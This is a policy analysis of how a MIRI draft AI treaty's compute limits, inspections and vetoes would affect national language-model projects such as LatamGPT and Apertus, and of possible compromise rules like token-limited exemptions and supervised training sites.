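Another commenter expects officials to resist MIRI's main threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP because it is a tenth of the EU's level for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. The same commenter suspects that political feasibility shaped the existing thresholds more than safety analysis did, which seems plausible. But governments would still have to sign the agreement, and most of the countries that a limit of 10²³ FLOP on adaptation would affect have never trained a leading model.

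### What states would lose under a limit of 10²³ FLOP

Of the nine adaptations compared earlier, only LatamGPT and Colosseum would exceed a limit of 10²³ FLOP per training run. The developers of the Basque model Latxa could make about 56 passes over their training text before reaching that limit. HiTZ reports that in preliminary tests, Latxa beat Meta's chat version of Llama "by a large margin" in Basque.

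How much the limit would constrain a project like LatamGPT depends on the base model:

| Base model | Parameters active for each token | Tokens allowed by 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 238 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 538 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion, of 1.04 trillion | 521 billion |

A new LatamGPT built on Gemma 4 could train on its whole corpus, plus 80 percent more tokens, without exceeding the limit. The limit therefore burdens governments less than the LatamGPT case suggests. It also provides less protection than drafters might assume, because a team could train a trillion-parameter Kimi model on more than twice as many tokens as it could the older and weaker Llama.

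States would lose more from restrictions on the models they could build next. LatamGPT's slides list a version that handles images as future work, and TeleSemana reports that CENIA wants to extend the model. An ambitious second version could easily need more than 10²³ FLOP. Governments that want to train large models from scratch would lose the most under the MIRI draft, since its general limit is less than a sixth of the compute Switzerland used to train Apertus.

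National projects would keep every model that exists when the agreement starts, and many uses don't need more. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents and got better results than with a Llama model, although Apertus is well behind the leading systems. An agreement would also remove one of these projects' main frustrations, that new open models overtake an adapted one within months, as vgaraujov observes. If the agreement stopped the leading developers from training larger models, a national model would stay useful for years.

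### Inspection, vetoes and the fear of being cut off

The MIRI draft would have American and Chinese inspectors examine the training data and approve the run for any training above 10²² FLOP. Some projects would give up little by showing inspectors their data. LatamGPT's corpus contains court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings, and CENIA has said that it will publish the dataset. But more than 75 institutions helped to supply the text, and an archive that allowed its records to be used for training may not have agreed to let foreign officials inspect them before training.

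Inspection is a bigger problem for text that a government wants to keep private, such as health records or diplomatic translations. Inspectors could read this text on site without taking copies, but they would still see its contents. A government could leave its most sensitive text out of the large training run and use it later in fine-tuning small enough to need no approval. In most cases that would be enough, because confidential collections are usually small compared with the rest of the corpus.

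The veto is harder to accept. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries were less concerned with what the model could do than with Washington's power to operate a "kill switch". A rule that let Washington and Beijing refuse a training run would give both governments a similar power. The memo also finds that catastrophic risks have not been central to these countries' debates about sovereignty. Many of them would therefore see the veto as a loss of control in return for protection they hadn't asked for.

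Fear of being cut off already pushes governments to train models from scratch, and CNAS links this fear to the growing share of projects that do so. A tight limit on adapting existing models could push more governments the same way, particularly in the years before an agreement takes effect. Apertus, the Swiss model trained from scratch, took 50 times as much computation as LatamGPT's added training. A country that trains from scratch also ends up with a larger cluster and a team that knows how to run it, which makes it harder to be sure later that the country is complying.

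It is doubtful that from-scratch training is also more dangerous. CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch are far behind the leading ones, so a country that trained from scratch would probably get a weaker model for the same money than if it had adapted Gemma. This supports MIRI's decision to set the stricter limit on adaptation. The main drawbacks of pushing states towards from-scratch training are the extra expense for them and the extra work for inspectors.

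A Stanford FSI memo discusses a bargain that might reduce the fear itself, in which the United States would guarantee a country access to its most advanced AI in return for commitments on safety and security. The memo suggests this as American policy, but a treaty could include a similar guarantee for existing models, obliging the larger powers not to withdraw them. It acknowledges that many governments don't consider the United States a reliable partner, and that those with nothing Washington wants would have little means of enforcing the promise. Open weights avoid part of this problem, because no one can withdraw a copy that a country has already downloaded.

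### Possible compromises

At least four rules fall between a ban and a general permission. The first two are worked out here from the evidence above, and no published proposal seems to contain them. The other two extend provisions of the MIRI draft.

| Rule | Who gains | Who bears the cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for language projects, with a token limit | Governments with large collections of text | Speakers of languages with little text | Developers use the tokens for mathematics and code |
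| List of approved base models | Inspectors, and developers of listed models | Teams that need a newer or unlisted base | Members block each other's models, or the list goes out of date |
| Ability tests before and after training | Projects that only add a language | Projects that improve their base, and the testers | Gains appear only after later fine-tuning |
| Supervised runs at an inspected site | Small states without large clusters | Whoever pays for the site, and states that want full control | The host or an inspecting power refuses access |

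**A language exemption with a token limit** would be the simplest rule to write. If the limit were 300 billion tokens, LatamGPT would be legal. But training on that many tokens takes 1.4 × 10²² FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP for one the size of Colosseum, so the rule would need a FLOP limit as well. The exemption would also let a developer train for any purpose on 30 times as many tokens as it took to transform the model in *PRISM*.

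Drafters could try to close that gap by limiting total training tokens to a fixed multiple of the distinct tokens in the local language. This would be better than requiring most of the text to be in the local language. That requirement would outlaw the Estonian project, where less than a fifth of the text was in Estonian, and a team that complied would risk the forgetting that replay prevents. The Estonian and Finnish runs used three to six times as many tokens in total as they had in the local language. With a ratio of six, a team with 8.6 billion Estonian tokens could train on about 52 billion in total. The limit works only for languages whose text is scarce, because it would hardly restrain a project in Spanish, and a government could claim the exemption for English.

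**A list of approved base models** would help inspectors most. They could keep a reference copy of each listed model, test methods for identifying models derived from it in advance, and study how further training changes it. Projects that start from Llama would lose nothing at first, but over time they would be tied to an ageing model, as LatamGPT was, unless the body that keeps the list added newer ones. With each addition, that body would be deciding which company's model the world may build on, and American and Chinese officials could easily end up vetoing each other's candidates.

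The list would have to depend on tests of the models, because developers document too little about training. *What Carries Forward* (2026) scored model releases against the criteria of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. Llama 3.1 got zero on each of the criteria covering the languages in its training data, the subject areas and how Meta measured the computation. Meta had published the total computation, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a rough data mixture that included 8 percent multilingual text, but the criteria require more detail. A list that required a full training history would exclude Llama 3.1, the base model that national projects use most.

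**Ability tests before and after training** come closest to measuring what drafters care about. MIRI would ideally limit abilities directly. The usual objection that tests come too late is weaker for continued pretraining than for a new model, because inspectors can test the base model in advance, then test checkpoints during the run and stop it if scores in programming or biology rise by more than an agreed margin. The draft already lets its technical body ask for checkpoints and pause a run. LatamGPT would have passed these tests, since it got worse at almost everything outside its region.

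Such tests need far more questions than evaluators often use. With 250 questions, as in the mathematics test above, and scores near 80 percent, inspectors comparing two independent scores could not reliably detect a gain smaller than about 7 points. With the academic test's 11,759 questions, they could detect gains of little more than one point. Faulty tests can also mislead inspectors. Gemma 4 got 21 percent on the medical exam in three runs, which is worse than guessing and almost certainly due to a fault in the test. If inspectors had recorded that as the "before" score, a later correct measurement would have looked like an alarming improvement.

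The more serious difficulty is that continued pretraining can prepare a model for gains that appear only after further training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trained a Llama 8B base on text with added passages of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved it substantially more than it improved versions trained on the same kind of text without those passages. A test at the end of the language run would miss part of such a gain. Inspectors could apply the same fine-tuning to the base and the checkpoint before comparing them, as in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, but that would add to the cost and still wouldn't reveal the gains from every later method.

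**Supervised runs at an inspected site** rely least on guessing what a developer intends. The draft's exceptions clause already allows supervised runs above the limits for activities that its director considers safe. For a language project, a government could bring its text and engineers to a cluster with sealed meters and restricted network connections, train the model there from a published base, and take the weights home. Inspectors would see the data on site and count the chip-hours. The engineers would still get the practice that Soto and the Singaporean team wanted.

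The world would not need many such sites. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 128 H200 chips could complete about 12 runs the size of LatamGPT's in a year. CNAS has counted roughly 60 national model projects in three and a half years, or about 17 a year. Even if every project needed a run of that size, and trial runs took nine times as much computation as the final ones, fewer than 2,000 chips would be enough. Regional centres could host them, and the new supercomputing centre in Arica, in northern Chile, is an obvious candidate for Latin America.

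A site in Chile would not help a Chilean project if Washington or Beijing could still refuse the run without giving a reason. The rules for the site could set fixed conditions: a base published before the agreement, a FLOP limit that counts all training added since then, and a margin on the ability tests. A run would go ahead after 30 days unless inspectors showed that it broke one of these conditions. The agency could not keep extending this deadline, as it could under the earlier treaty draft. The United States and China would give up some control over runs of around 10²³ FLOP, but they could still stop a run whose records or test results were wrong. Governments would also have less reason to train where nobody could monitor them.
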